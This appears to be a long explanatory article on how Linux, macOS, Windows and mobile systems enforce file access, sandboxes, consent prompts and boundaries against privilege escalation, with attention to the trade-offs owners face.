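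Apple's *File System Details* describes sandbox limits as "subtractive, not additive". The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* describes a similar rule for the feature that lets Linux programs restrict themselves. A layer permits access to a file if any one of its rules matches, but every layer must permit the access, and so must the owner permissions and any other security module.

Schaufler (2022), in *Authoritative hooks*, argued that letting one layer overrule the others would have made it impossible to combine Linux security modules. If one module allowed an access and another denied it, the kernel would need a ranking to decide between them, and the lower-ranked module's decision would no longer be final.

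The exceptions mostly loosen the owner permissions. For example, root can override them, and a Mac administrator can tell the system to ignore file ownership on a removable disk, but neither exception cancels a sandbox.

Suppose Alice runs the photo tool on Linux in a sandbox that lets it open only her Pictures folder, and the tool tries to read her SSH key. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, describe the path such a request takes:

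1. The tool makes the system call to open the key, and the kernel follows the file's name to its internal record of the file.
2. The kernel checks for ordinary errors and then the owner permissions, which allow the access as before. If they had not, the kernel would normally have refused without consulting any security module.
3. Just before opening the file, the kernel calls the security modules. The system policy has no rule against the access, but the key is outside the Pictures folder, so the sandbox refuses.
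4. The kernel returns an error instead of a file descriptor. The tool can try again, but it will get the same answer.

The check comes after the kernel has found the file because the same name can later refer to a different file. If a module approved the name first, the tool could request a harmless photograph, then replace it with a link to the key before the kernel looked up the name.

The table applies the rule to several requests on a Mac, which also uses consent.

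| Request | Owner permissions | System policy | Sandbox | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo tool opens a picture that its sandbox permits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Allowed |
| The same tool opens Alice's SSH key | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Refused |
| A tool without a sandbox opens a tax return in Documents, and Alice declines the request | Yes | Yes | None | No | Refused |
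| A tool without a sandbox opens her SSH key | Yes | Yes | None | Not needed | Allowed |
| A program running as root changes a protected system file | Yes | No | None | Not needed | Refused |

The tool without a sandbox gets the SSH key because no layer covers that case. *Permissions, privacy and security* (2025), an article on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, lists the locations that required the user's consent to access in macOS Sequoia (2024). The list includes Desktop, Documents, Downloads, cloud storage, external and network disks, and backups, but not the .ssh folder.

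### What the kernel cannot judge

When a program requests a file, the kernel can identify the process, the file and the operation, but not the purpose. A backup program and a program that steals data can both read all of Alice's documents and send copies to a remote server. A rule can allow one and forbid the other only if somebody has already decided which program to trust.

The kernel also cannot determine whether a program uses its permitted access well. A photo tool that may change the files in Pictures can rename them as Alice wants, or encrypt them all and demand a ransom. Reading raises a similar problem, which Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement: letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. The kernel can come close to confining the photo tool by blocking its network access, but an email program needs both Alice's messages and the network,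 so blocking the network would stop it from working.

Even a program without network access may be able to leak data through a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. It could keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and idle to signal a 0, while a second program that has network access reads the signal by measuring how fast its own work runs. Loscocco and his colleagues accepted that mandatory rules leave such channels open, but still thought the rules were worth having because they raise the level of skill an attacker needs.

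A program can also get a trusted service to do what the program itself isn't allowed to do. The NSA paper describes a hardware token that stores cryptographic keys and never reveals them. Once the user has activated it, a hostile program can't copy the keys but may be able to use the token to sign anything. The same applies to an SSH agent, a helper program that holds Alice's unlocked key and uses it on request. If the photo tool's sandbox blocks the key file but lets the tool contact the agent, the tool can still log in to her servers.

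X11, an older Linux window system, lets applications capture each other's windows and inject fake keystrokes. McVittie called it a poor privilege boundary for this reason. A sandboxed game could type a command into Alice's terminal window, and the terminal, which has full access, would run it. Both steps look normal to the kernel, because the game must talk to the display service to appear on screen and terminals routinely start programs.

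Asking Alice to confirm every use of such a service would be impractical, as Loscocco and his colleagues said of their token. They wanted the operating system to identify the calling program to the service, so that the service could apply its own rules. This works only if each service's developers build in those rules. Wayland, the successor to X11 on most Linux desktops, keeps applications apart much better, but replacing the features that people had built on X11's weaker separation took years.

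### Other places to put the check

Object capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, would also remove the photo tool's ambient authority. The tool would start with no access to Alice's files and receive a reference to each one it needs. These references must be unforgeable, and on a system that runs arbitrary machine code, the kernel usually ensures that they are. Capabilities are therefore another way for the kernel to enforce protection.

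Loscocco and his colleagues doubted that typical capability systems could support mandatory rules with enough flexibility and assurance. Miller, Yee and Shapiro later disputed the related belief that capability systems cannot confine programs at all. On desktops, a more practical obstacle to capability systems is that existing software is written to open any file in the user's home directory by name.

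A language runtime can enforce limits without help from the kernel if it controls all the code it runs. Java's designers took this approach in the 1990s for small programs that browsers downloaded from the web. The language kept a program out of memory that did not belong to it, and a component called the Security Manager controlled which files and connections the program could use. Loscocco and his colleagues pointed out that the runtime accepted some compiled code that broke the language's rules, that much of the Java system was machine code outside those rules, and that other programs could tamper with the runtime's files. The runtime also gave no protection against hostile software written in other languages. Java's developers permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. Web browsers still use the language runtime to confine pages, but the major ones also run pages in processes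 sandboxed by the operating system, in case the runtime fails.

Microkernels address Anderson's demand for a small mechanism by moving file systems, drivers and other services out of the kernel into separate processes, so that a flaw in one need not expose everything. Their small size also makes proof possible. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 microkernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, matched its specification. But a file service running outside such a kernel still has to decide whether the photo tool may read Alice's key, and if it copies the old Unix rule, it will allow the access. Loscocco and his colleagues similarly criticized the microkernels of their day for offering basic protection mechanisms but often no coherent way to state a policy.

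Virtual machines put the protection boundary below the operating system. A hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines, and each runs its own kernel. A hostile program that takes over one kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the others. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a desktop kernel, which makes it easier to check. Anderson's panel proposed exploring this design alongside a single secure operating system.

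Using separate virtual machines isolates programs well but makes sharing awkward. If Alice keeps her bank documents in one virtual machine and tries unfamiliar software in another, that software can't reach the documents. But if she puts her programming project, its passwords and fifty npm packages into a single machine, each package can read everything there. She can split her work across more machines, but then she must keep moving files between them, and each shared folder or clipboard is another route for an attack.

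Good systems combine these designs, which differ in how much code Alice has to trust and how finely she can share her files. Each design still needs a check that the confined program cannot change.

### What the owner pays

If the system can't distinguish Alice's own actions from those of programs running as her, a mechanism that blocks the programs also blocks Alice. Most complaints about kernel enforcement come from this problem.

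Sandboxing breaks older software first, because much of it was written to assume full access. McVittie explained that such programs need access in advance to everything they might touch, which makes their sandbox "extremely leaky". If Alice refuses, they stop working. Some programs for sharing the screen or remapping the keyboard worked on X11 only because X11 didn't isolate applications from each other. McVittie added that a perfectly secure framework with no working applications is of no practical use. Sandboxing can also weaken security, because some of the kernel features it relies on give attackers more code to probe, and a flaw in that code can break the boundary between users.

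The failures can also be baffling. The Eclectic Light Company describes cases where Mac users can't save changes to ordinary documents. The apparent cause is a hidden label that seems to record which app may edit the file, though its exact role is unclear. The mechanism behind System Integrity Protection usually protects the label, so the owner can't simply delete it. One workaround is to copy the document to another disk and back, which lets her remove the label.

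A more serious objection is that mandatory rules give power to whoever writes them, and on a personal computer, if Alice doesn't write them, the vendor usually does. A Mac app's sandbox depends on its entitlements, a list of special permissions that the developer includes in the app's signature. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that users can't change them. If a sandboxed app can't open a folder that Alice needs, all she can do is contact the developer. She can't tighten the limits in the ordinary settings either, because developers who sell outside Apple's App Store choose whether to use a sandbox at all.

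The kernel enforces a rule equally well whether the vendor wrote it to stop theft or to protect its own business. On the iPad, Apple uses kernel enforcement to control which apps people may install. An owner who cannot inspect every file on her device also finds it harder to discover what any software, including the vendor's, is doing.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, made the case for experienced users in August 2024. He wanted most of his applications to run in a sandbox and need permission to use the camera, microphone and screen. But he also wanted to give the programs he trusted lasting full access. Instead, macOS kept asking him to confirm permissions he had already granted, and he sometimes had to go three or four levels deep into its settings to do so.

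Gruber compared the Mac to a table saw. About a decade earlier, table saws were cutting off more than 4,000 fingers a year in the United States. SawStop makes a saw that stops the blade when it detects skin. Very wet wood can also trigger the brake, so the saw has a warning light that shows when this would happen and a bypass mode that turns the brake off. Gruber thought the Mac should likewise be safe by default, with an override for people who know what they are doing. He thought people who need more protection should use an iPad, because a computer that can do everything can also hurt its user.

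His complaint about repeated prompts is strong. A user who has already decided learns little from the fifth identical question, and the evidence on attention suggests she will read it less carefully than the first. Repeated prompts also go against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "psychological acceptability", under which a protection mechanism should be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

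The division between gullible and expert users is less convincing. Gruber recalled no problem with malware in more than thirty years on the Mac, but he attributed the safety of its early decades partly to obscurity and perhaps luck. Expertise would not have revealed the backdoor in xz, and ChainDrop spread through the machines of professional programmers. The saw also differs from a computer because no one is trying to trick the carpenter into turning on bypass mode, whereas an attacker may use a malicious installer to tell Alice that she must switch off a protection to continue.

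### Letting the owner through

Some of these burdens disappear if the system treats an ordinary action as permission, as Flatpak does when Alice picks a file in its trusted dialog. McVittie noted that applications built with recent versions of GTK, a common Linux toolkit, use this dialog automatically when running in a Flatpak sandbox, so developers don't have to rewrite them.

Apple's text editor, TextEdit, works in a similar way. It runs in a sandbox with an entitlement to read and write the files a user selects, as a developer's listing shows in *Sanboxed Apps Reading Extended Security Information (ACL)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

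Alice was going to pick a file anyway, so this method avoids asking her a separate question that she might answer carelessly. It brings much of the benefit of capabilities to programs that weren't written to use them. It suits editors and image viewers best. A compiler may read thousands of files that nobody picks individually, and a backup program needs access to nearly everything. Alice could give the compiler access to one project folder, which is still far less than her whole account, but she has to decide whether she trusts the backup program.

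For programs of that kind, the owner needs an override that the programs can't operate. Solar Designer suggested a physical button to combine isolation with full control. If a newly installed file manager needed access to everything, a trusted part of the system would ask the owner for approval. A dedicated light would show that only this part was in control and that the list of requested privileges was truthful and complete. The owner would read the list and press the button. He conceded that this might be too cumbersome for typical users. The design is in effect the trusted path called for in the NSA paper, with hardware to prevent imitation.

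Existing overrides are often much cruder. A Mac's owner can switch off System Integrity Protection, but on a Mac with Apple processors this also lowers the security of the startup process. An owner who wants to exempt one tool from one rule therefore weakens the protection against every program. An override closer to what Gruber asked for would apply to one program, last until the owner revoked it, and be easy to find later.

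Kernel enforcement does not have to give the vendor control, because someone other than the mechanism's builder can write the policy. The Linux framework was meant to support many sets of rules, and an owner with root access can choose or replace them. But if she becomes root by typing a password into a desktop that hostile software already controls, the software may capture the password and change the rules too. To prevent this, she needs a separate channel, such as Solar Designer's button, or at least an account that she doesn't use for everyday work.

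An override doesn't protect an owner who uses it without understanding the request. Stephen Smoogen, replying to Solar Designer, expected many people to click "OK" blindly, and suggested an indicator that would turn redder with each powerful app they installed. Specialists also misjudge the trade-off. Smoogen mentioned how hard it was to explain to someone who had wanted everything in containers (isolated environments for running programs) that being able to log in to a container and debug it also removed the security they wanted.

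## Why do operating systems treat privilege escalation differently?

Privilege escalation means gaining access that a system's designers meant to withhold. Linux, macOS and Windows restrict different things, so the same act can be an attack on one and normal operation on another. For example, Apple treats it as a flaw in macOS if a program running as root reads a user's photo library without the user's consent, but on Linux root normally has access to everything, including those photos.

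People use the term for three different steps:

- An ordinary account gains root access, or administrator access on Windows. Alice's photo tool could then change system software and read the files of every account.
- Root gains control of the kernel. A process running as root must still make requests to the kernel, whereas code inside the kernel can change the checks themselves.
- One application gains another's data. The photo tool reads Alice's browser cookies or her SSH key without leaving her account.

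An attacker need not take these steps in order. A kernel flaw can carry a program straight from an ordinary account into the kernel.

The flaws a vendor fixes are the best guide to which security boundaries it defends. If it considers a way of crossing a boundary to be a vulnerability, it issues a security update, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Otherwise, it may leave the flaw unfixed for years.

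### Linux and the sudo password

Linux has no single vendor, but the kernel's developers and the distributions agree that an ordinary account must not become root without authorisation. In January 2022, for example, the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in polkit, a service that handles requests for administrative actions. The flaw, which dated from 2009, let any account on most distributions become root. The distributions treated it as a serious vulnerability and issued fixes.

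Alice also needs a legitimate way to become root, for instance to change system settings. On most Linux desktops this is sudo, a command that asks for her own password and then runs another command as root. The password prompt stops a stranger at her unlocked laptop from becoming root, and it gives her a moment to reconsider a dangerous command.

Requiring a password for sudo does little against a hostile program already running in the user's account, because the program can capture the password the next time the user runs sudo. The program can also change the settings that determine what happens when the user types a command, so it can even show a fake password prompt.

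The program hasn't exploited a flaw, so a distribution has nothing to patch. Solar Designer listed the missing isolation between user and root among the defects of desktop Linux and blamed the usual advice to run sudo from an everyday account. The pseudonymous critic madaidan, disputing Linux's reputation for security, calls the sudo password "security theatre".

That claim is slightly overstated, because the attack takes time and fails if Alice never uses sudo while the program is present, for example because she logs in to a separate account for administrative work. madaidan accepts that similar attacks work on other systems but considers them much harder there. Windows can show its prompt on a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot control, and macOS can shield the keyboard while someone types a password. Part of the critique is outdated because it relies on X11, which lets any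 application record keystrokes. Wayland prevents that, but it doesn't stop a program from imitating the sudo prompt in Alice's terminal.

On a traditional Linux system, a program running as root can take control of the kernel with little further difficulty. Root can load kernel modules, which are pieces of code that become part of the running kernel. Drivers are often kernel modules, but root can load a malicious module in the same way.

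Lockdown mode, added to the mainline Linux kernel in 2019, limits root's control over the kernel. The Linux manual describes it as protection against unauthorised changes to the running kernel. It blocks root from loading unsigned modules or writing directly to kernel memory. A stricter setting is also meant to stop root from reading secrets in kernel memory. Fedora, Ubuntu and Debian turn lockdown on if the computer started with Secure Boot, which checks that the startup software has a trusted signature.

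Root's power over the kernel can be a feature on one Linux computer and a vulnerability on another, depending on whether lockdown is enabled. In 2020, two methods root could use to bypass lockdown received CVE numbers. Without lockdown, root would not have needed either method, because it could have loaded a kernel module instead. Lockdown protects only the kernel, though, so root can still read all of Alice's files.

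Traditional Linux does not guarantee that one application can't read another's data, so nobody would report a bug if the photo tool read Alice's SSH key. If the tool had first escaped from a Flatpak sandbox, however, the flaw that let it escape would be a vulnerability.

### Limits on root in macOS

On a Mac, too, a hostile program may trick the owner into typing her password and use it to become root. But it gains less from root access, because System Integrity Protection (SIP) stops root from changing protected system files, and Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which asks the owner before letting a program access certain private data, also applies to root.

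Apple defends these limits in its security updates. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) lists the flaws fixed in March 2026. Two entries cover flaws that might let an app gain root privileges, which any Unix vendor would fix. Two others cover flaws that might let a program that already has root delete protected system files. On a traditional Linux system this would not be a flaw, because root may delete any file. About twenty more entries cover ways an app might reach sensitive or protected user data, and most of them do not mention root.

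Apple has also fixed flaws that exposed private data to root. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20603* (2026) reproduces Apple's record of a flaw that might let an app with root privileges access private information. Apple fixed it in macOS 26.3 by redacting more sensitive details in the affected output. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-43318* describes a similar flaw that could let a root program bypass entitlement checks.

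The March list contains no flaw that took a program from root into the kernel, but Apple also protects the kernel from root. In December 2024 it fixed a flaw, reported by Microsoft, that let root bypass System Integrity Protection by installing a kernel extension, the Mac's equivalent of a kernel module. On a Mac with Apple processors, the owner can allow other companies' kernel extensions only by restarting into a recovery system and lowering the startup security, which a program running as root can't do for her.

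Apple also pays researchers who report flaws. In October 2025, Apple (2025) announced new rules for these rewards and named TCC bypasses among its top categories. Two months later, the macOS researcher Csaba Fitzl noticed that the reward for a full bypass had fallen from $30,500 to $5,000, as 9to5Mac reported.

Apple tries to protect private data on the Mac even from root, but it pays far less for reports of breaches there than on the iPhone. It currently offers $5,000 for proving a TCC bypass with an unsandboxed Mac app, or $10,000 if the app also escapes the App Sandbox. A malicious iPhone app that obtains sensitive user data can earn up to $100,000. Because iPhone apps always run in a sandbox, the fairer comparison is with the $10,000 reward, which makes the iPhone reward up to ten times as high. Apple may pay less for Mac flaws because it considers them less important or because researchers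 find them more easily, and neither reason is reassuring for Mac owners.

### Windows and the prompt that is not a boundary

Microsoft's published servicing criteria are whether a reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough for an update. If a flaw doesn't meet both, Microsoft by default considers it only for a future version of Windows. Microsoft lists ten boundaries, including those between users, between virtual machines, and between ordinary programs and the kernel. Windows components are not boundaries unless Microsoft names them as boundaries.

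User Account Control (UAC), the prompt that asks whether an app may make changes to the computer, is not on the list. Microsoft classifies it as defence in depth, meaning protection that may help but has known limits. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue updates to fix ways around UAC or pay rewards for reporting them.

The reason lies in how Microsoft tried to change people's habits. Before Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, most home users ran every program with administrator rights, and developers relied on that. UAC kept these users as administrators but split their access in two:

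1. When Alice signs in to an administrator account, Windows creates two tokens. A token is a record of a process's user and privileges. One token carries limited rights and the other full rights.
2. Her programs normally start with the limited token.
3. If a program needs more, Windows asks Alice. If she agrees, the program starts with the full token.

Both tokens belong to the same account, so limited and full-rights programs share a home folder and many settings. A limited program can change something that a full-rights program will later use. In a later account of the design, Microsoft calls this shared profile a major compromise. Neowin's *Microsoft*, a report from the Vista years, quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, as saying that UAC had openings by design, for compatibility and convenience. Because UAC did not define a boundary, Russinovich did not regard ways through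 it as security bugs, however easy they were.

Windows 7 weakened the protection further. To reduce prompts, Microsoft let some of its own programs gain full rights without asking the user, and attackers learned to misuse them. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, notes that a public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC. Microsoft has blocked some in major updates, but others still work silently on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones.

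Alice is better protected if her everyday account is a standard account without administrator rights. Moving from a standard account to an administrator's account crosses the boundary between users, which Microsoft does defend. But the first account Windows creates on a home computer is an administrator account, and many owners never create another.

The line between administrator and kernel is also not a security boundary in Windows. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base because they can turn off security features and uninstall updates. In a severity guide, Microsoft states that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

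Microsoft has nevertheless made it harder to get from administrator to kernel, though neither of the following changes makes that line a boundary. In Windows 11 version 26H2, the kernel no longer trusts an older class of signed drivers by default, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026). Microsoft is also gradually bringing memory integrity, which allows only trusted drivers and kernel code to run, to more computers, according to *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices*.

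The one exception is the Secure Kernel, a small second kernel that recent versions of Windows can run and that virtualisation hardware keeps apart from the main one. Microsoft defends this kernel even against administrators. In May 2026 it added a related promise to its criteria, that an attacker with administrator rights should not be able to extract cryptographic keys that this technology protects. This brings Windows closer to macOS, because some secrets are out of an administrator's reach.

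Whether a security boundary protects one application's data from another depends on the kind of application. Apps in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox, are behind a boundary. Microsoft also lists a boundary between processes, but it forbids only unauthorised access, and ordinary programs running under the same account usually have permission to access each other's data.

Controlled Folder Access, a Windows feature that protects chosen folders from untrusted programs, overlaps in purpose with TCC on macOS. Apple treats a TCC bypass as a vulnerability, but Microsoft by default does not treat a bypass of Controlled Folder Access as one.

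### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes the newer Windows feature of that name, which is meant to repair the main weakness of UAC. Alice's programs still start with limited rights. When one needs more, she confirms with Windows Hello, using her face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then runs the program under a hidden second account with its own profile, and destroys the token when the program ends. Because the accounts are separate, the photo tool can no longer tamper with the full-rights program's settings just by editing Alice's own. Microsoft also removed the exceptions that had let some programs skip the prompt.

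While developing the new feature, Microsoft invited a Project Zero researcher to look for weaknesses. The researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed. Some were old UAC problems, and others were mistakes in the new feature. One was a quirk the researcher had known about for years, which became usable only because of how the feature created sessions for its hidden account.

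The feature appeared in an optional update in October 2025, but Microsoft disabled it by 1 December because of a compatibility problem. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) announced that the feature was beginning to roll out again. It was off by default, and stayed off by default in version 26H2 that autumn, so owners who don't know about it will still have UAC. Administrators can turn it on through Intune or Group Policy, tools that companies use to manage their computers.

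Administrator Protection's status as a security boundary is less clear than its design. Project Zero understood the aim to be a boundary that Microsoft could defend by fixing bypasses as security issues. But the August release notes say that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Two months earlier, Microsoft had fixed a bypass and rated it Important. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) records a severity of 7.8 out of 10 for the bypass and no known attacks using it.

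These positions are compatible because the servicing criteria allow Microsoft to fix flaws in security features as well as security boundaries. The fixes are more encouraging than Microsoft's record on UAC. But the criteria, last revised in May 2026, don't mention Administrator Protection, so they don't assure owners that Microsoft will fix the next bypass.

Even a perfect version would depend on Alice's judgement. Project Zero points out that the program named in the prompt may not reveal what someone is about to do with administrator rights. If she approves a malicious installer, it gets those rights.

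### Phones and Chromebooks

Android, iOS and ChromeOS instead treat each app as a separate security subject, so the system can grant or refuse access to each one individually.

Android separates apps using the same user-based permissions that fail to protect Alice on her Linux desktop, but it gives each app its own user number. If the photo tool has the number 10123 and her SSH app has 10145, the kernel keeps their private files apart just as it keeps Bob out of Alice's .ssh folder. Android also adds mandatory rules that restrict even root processes. iOS similarly sandboxes each app and gives it a private storage area.

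ChromeOS relies heavily on the browser's separation of websites. On Chromebooks that support them, it runs Android apps and optional Linux software in virtual machines. But programs inside the Linux environment can share one account's files. If Alice installs the photo tool there and also keeps her SSH key there, the tool could read the key, much as it could on a Linux desktop, although the virtual machine separates the tool from the rest of the Chromebook.

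Vendors can keep apps isolated from one another because they built these systems without giving every app access to the owner's files. They can protect root access because the owner doesn't normally have it. An unmodified Android phone has no sudo password for a malicious app to steal, and an owner can get root on ChromeOS itself only by switching to developer mode, which erases local data.

Shared kernels are still a weakness because a kernel flaw that an app can exploit can undo the separation between apps. This is one reason Apple offers up to $500,000 for an attack on the kernel from a malicious iPhone app. Solar Designer judged the Linux kernel "quite poor" at resisting attacks from a program on the same machine, and added that Android did not change that.

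### Does root matter if the data is already exposed?

The blog post *Privilege escalation vulnerabilities don't really matter* (wheybags, 2024) argues that people worry too much about programs becoming root. Everything a desktop owner cares about is in her ordinary account, so a malicious program running there gains little from root.

One way to measure what an attacker gains from privilege escalation is to compare what they can reach before and after it. An unsandboxed program on a single-user Linux desktop can already reach nearly all the valuable data, so escalation gives a thief little more. The npm worm Shai-Hulud, for example, collected access tokens using only the permissions of the users who ran it.

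wheybags accepts some exceptions: computers with several users, machines that run several isolated services, vulnerable system components that listen on the network, and secrets kept in root's own directory. The post treats these as rare and asks whether a kernel that ignored privilege escalation might be simpler and faster.

The largest omission is the sandbox. Alice's browser confines web pages to processes that can reach almost none of her files. A malicious page that takes over one of these processes gives the attacker almost nothing, while breaking out gives the attacker most of her valuable data. Apple's rewards for attacks through Safari reflect this. It offers up to $10,000 for running code inside the confined process, $300,000 for escaping the sandbox, and $1,000,000 for reaching the kernel. The sandbox relies on the kernel to refuse requests, so it would be useless if the kernel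 didn't prevent escalation.

Root access also makes an infection harder to find and remove. A hostile program can survive a restart without root by adding itself to the programs that start when Alice logs in, but she may be able to find it from another account or with a security tool that has more privileges. A program with root access can often alter that tool, and code in the kernel can hide files and processes from it. Alice can then no longer trust what her computer reports about itself, and has to reinstall the system from a clean source.

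Attackers also want administrator rights so that they can switch off defences, which is one of Microsoft's stated reasons for Administrator Protection. On Windows, for example, ransomware needs these rights to delete the earlier versions of files that the system stores, from which Alice might otherwise recover her documents. Malware regularly uses UAC bypasses, which suggests that attackers find the extra privileges useful.

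Separate accounts matter even on a computer with one owner. Alice might keep her banking in its own account, or run programs she doesn't trust in an account that holds few files. She could run an AI agent there too. The separation between accounts then acts as a sandbox, but any flaw that lets an ordinary account gain root also lets the untrusted program reach her main account.

wheybags also overstates what every program can reach without root. According to the post, malicious code in the user's account can read all her files, record her keystrokes and read the memory of her other programs. This is close to true on some traditional desktops. But macOS requires consent for access to several kinds of files and for monitoring the keyboard, and Ubuntu by default stops ordinary programs from reading the memory of programs they did not start.

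The argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of priorities. If a program has full access to Alice's account, preventing it from gaining root still leaves her most valuable data exposed, and isolating applications from each other would help her more. But that isolation also depends on preventing confined programs from gaining root or compromising the kernel, since either could let them escape.

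The table compares how each system treats the three steps in its usual configuration.

| System | Ordinary account to root or administrator | Root or administrator to kernel | One application to another's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux desktop | Defended against flaws, but a hostile program can usually capture the sudo password in time | Barely defended without lockdown mode | Not defended for ordinary programs; a sandbox can add a boundary |
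| macOS | Defended against flaws, but a program can trick the owner into giving her password | Defended, including by SIP | Defended for data covered by TCC, even against root; many other files remain open to unsandboxed programs |
| Windows | Defended for standard accounts; UAC is not a boundary, and Administrator Protection is off by default | Not a boundary for the main kernel; the Secure Kernel is defended | Defended for apps in an AppContainer; mostly open between ordinary programs |
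| Android | Defended; the owner normally has no root access | Restricted by mandatory rules that also apply to root | Defended; each app has its own user number |
| iOS | Defended; the owner has no root access | Defended | Defended; each app has its own sandbox |
| ChromeOS | Defended; root requires developer mode | Restricted; kernel modules must come from the verified system disk | Defended between websites; programs in the Linux environment can share files |

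## How does macOS confine a program?

macOS checks a program before its first launch, to find out who made it and whether Apple recognises it as malicious. Once the program is running, other mechanisms limit what it can reach. Many of these checks depend on how the program arrived or on choices its developer made, so two versions of the same program can face very different limits. Suppose the maker of Alice's photo tool offers it both as an application, which she downloads with Safari, and as a command-line tool, which she installs through Terminal, the Mac's program for typing commands.

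### From the browser to the first launch

When Alice downloads the application, Safari attaches a quarantine mark to the file. The mark is stored outside the file's contents and records when the file arrived and which program fetched it. If the download is a zip archive, the Mac's own unpacking tool copies the mark to the application inside. The mark makes macOS run its full set of checks when Alice first opens the application, but it doesn't block anything by itself. Any program running as Alice can remove the mark, because she owns the file.

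Apple calls these checks Gatekeeper. A system process named syspolicyd makes the decision, and a kernel module holds up the launch until it has an answer. There are four parts:

1. The application needs a signature made with a Developer ID, a certificate that Apple issues to members of its developer programme, which costs $99 a year. The signature also reveals whether anyone has changed the application since the developer signed it.
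2. The application must be notarized. Before releasing it, the developer uploads it to Apple, where an automated service scans it for known malware and issues a ticket. Gatekeeper looks for the ticket in the application or fetches it from Apple.
3. XProtect, Apple's built-in malware scanner, compares the application with patterns of known malware. Apple updates these patterns separately from macOS.
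4. macOS asks Alice whether she wants to open an application from the internet.

If the signature or the ticket is missing, macOS refuses to open the application, but Alice can override this in System Settings. Before macOS Sequoia (2024), she could do so by holding the Control key and clicking the application, and malicious installers often displayed instructions for doing this.

Passing Gatekeeper means that somebody with an Apple certificate signed the application and that Apple had not recognised it as malware. An attacker who hijacks an honest developer's release process can meet both conditions. Gatekeeper is more useful after someone discovers an attack, because Apple can revoke the certificate or the ticket and stop the application from opening on other Macs. XProtect rescans an application when it changes or when Apple updates the patterns, and removes some known malware in the background.

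### Limits that come with the signature

The signature covers a fingerprint of each page of the program's code, and after launch the kernel compares each page with its fingerprint as it loads the page into memory. On Macs with Apple processors, every program in machine code needs a valid signature. This can be an "ad hoc" signature, which programming tools can add and which lets the system detect later changes but doesn't identify the maker. Intel Macs can run unsigned programs, but Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* describes macOS 26 as the last release with full support for Intel Macs.

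The Hardened Runtime protects a program from other programs. Without it, the photo tool could start Alice's video-calling application with an instruction to load an extra library, which could then use the camera access she had granted for calls. With the Hardened Runtime, the kernel and the system's program loader ignore such instructions, reject libraries from other developers and prevent debuggers from attaching. Notarization requires it, but developers can request exceptions through entitlements, for example to support plug-ins made by other companies.

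An application in the App Sandbox gets a private folder, called a container, and can reach little else unless its entitlements allow it or Alice selects a file. The kernel enforces these limits from the moment the developer's code starts to run.

Apple requires the App Sandbox for applications in the Mac App Store. It is optional for applications distributed elsewhere, even notarized ones. This allows developers to distribute some utilities that couldn't work in the sandbox, but it also allows the maker of a malicious application to avoid it.

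### Consent and the system's own files

Suppose the photo application has no sandbox and tries to read a file in Alice's Documents folder. The kernel's sandbox module applies some rules even to programs without a sandbox. It intercepts the request and, through another system process, queries tccd, which stores Alice's TCC decisions. If Alice has not decided yet, macOS asks her. The kernel then opens the file or returns an error. According to Apple's security guide, the system has enforced consent for files since macOS 10.15 (2019). Alice can withdraw her consent later under Files & Folders in the settings, as Apple's *Mac User Guide* explains.

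The kernel does less to protect some other private data. If a program requests Alice's contacts through the usual system service, that service checks with tccd and decides whether to return them. A flaw in the service can therefore expose the contacts even if the kernel works correctly.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes consent from intent. An application needs the user's consent to use the camera, so macOS shows a prompt. When the user picks a document in the system's file dialog, as in TextEdit, macOS treats that choice as intent and doesn't show a further prompt.

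SIP protects macOS itself. The kernel refuses changes to protected system files, even from root, unless the program making them has an entitlement from Apple. It also stops other programs from tampering with Apple's system processes, including tccd. TCC depends on this, because a program that controlled tccd could approve its own requests. Since 2020, macOS has kept most of its system files on a separate read-only volume with a cryptographic seal, which reveals any change.

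### A tool installed through Terminal

Now suppose Alice installs the command-line version with npm. Unlike Safari, npm doesn't add a quarantine mark, so most of Gatekeeper's checks never start. The same is true of curl, a common command for downloading files. The table compares the two routes.

| Check | Who carries it out | Does the kernel enforce it? | Application from Safari | Tool installed through Terminal |
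|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine mark | The program that downloads the file | No | Added | Usually missing |
| Gatekeeper and notarization | syspolicyd | It holds the launch until syspolicyd answers | Required, unless Alice overrides it | Usually skipped |
| XProtect | Apple's scanner | It can block the launch after a match | Scanned | Machine code still scanned |
| Code signature | The kernel and a helper process | Yes | Developer ID | An ad hoc signature is enough |
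| Hardened Runtime | The kernel and the program loader | Yes | Needed for notarization | Optional |
| App Sandbox | The kernel's sandbox module | Yes | Only if the developer chose it | Rare |
| TCC | tccd and the services that hold the data | For files, yes | Judged by the application's own permissions | Usually judged by Terminal's permissions |
| SIP | The kernel | Yes | Applies | Applies |

Much of what npm installs is JavaScript, not machine code. If the photo tool is written in JavaScript, macOS launches Node, which reads the tool's code as an ordinary file. The signature check covers Node, which is genuine, but not the tool.

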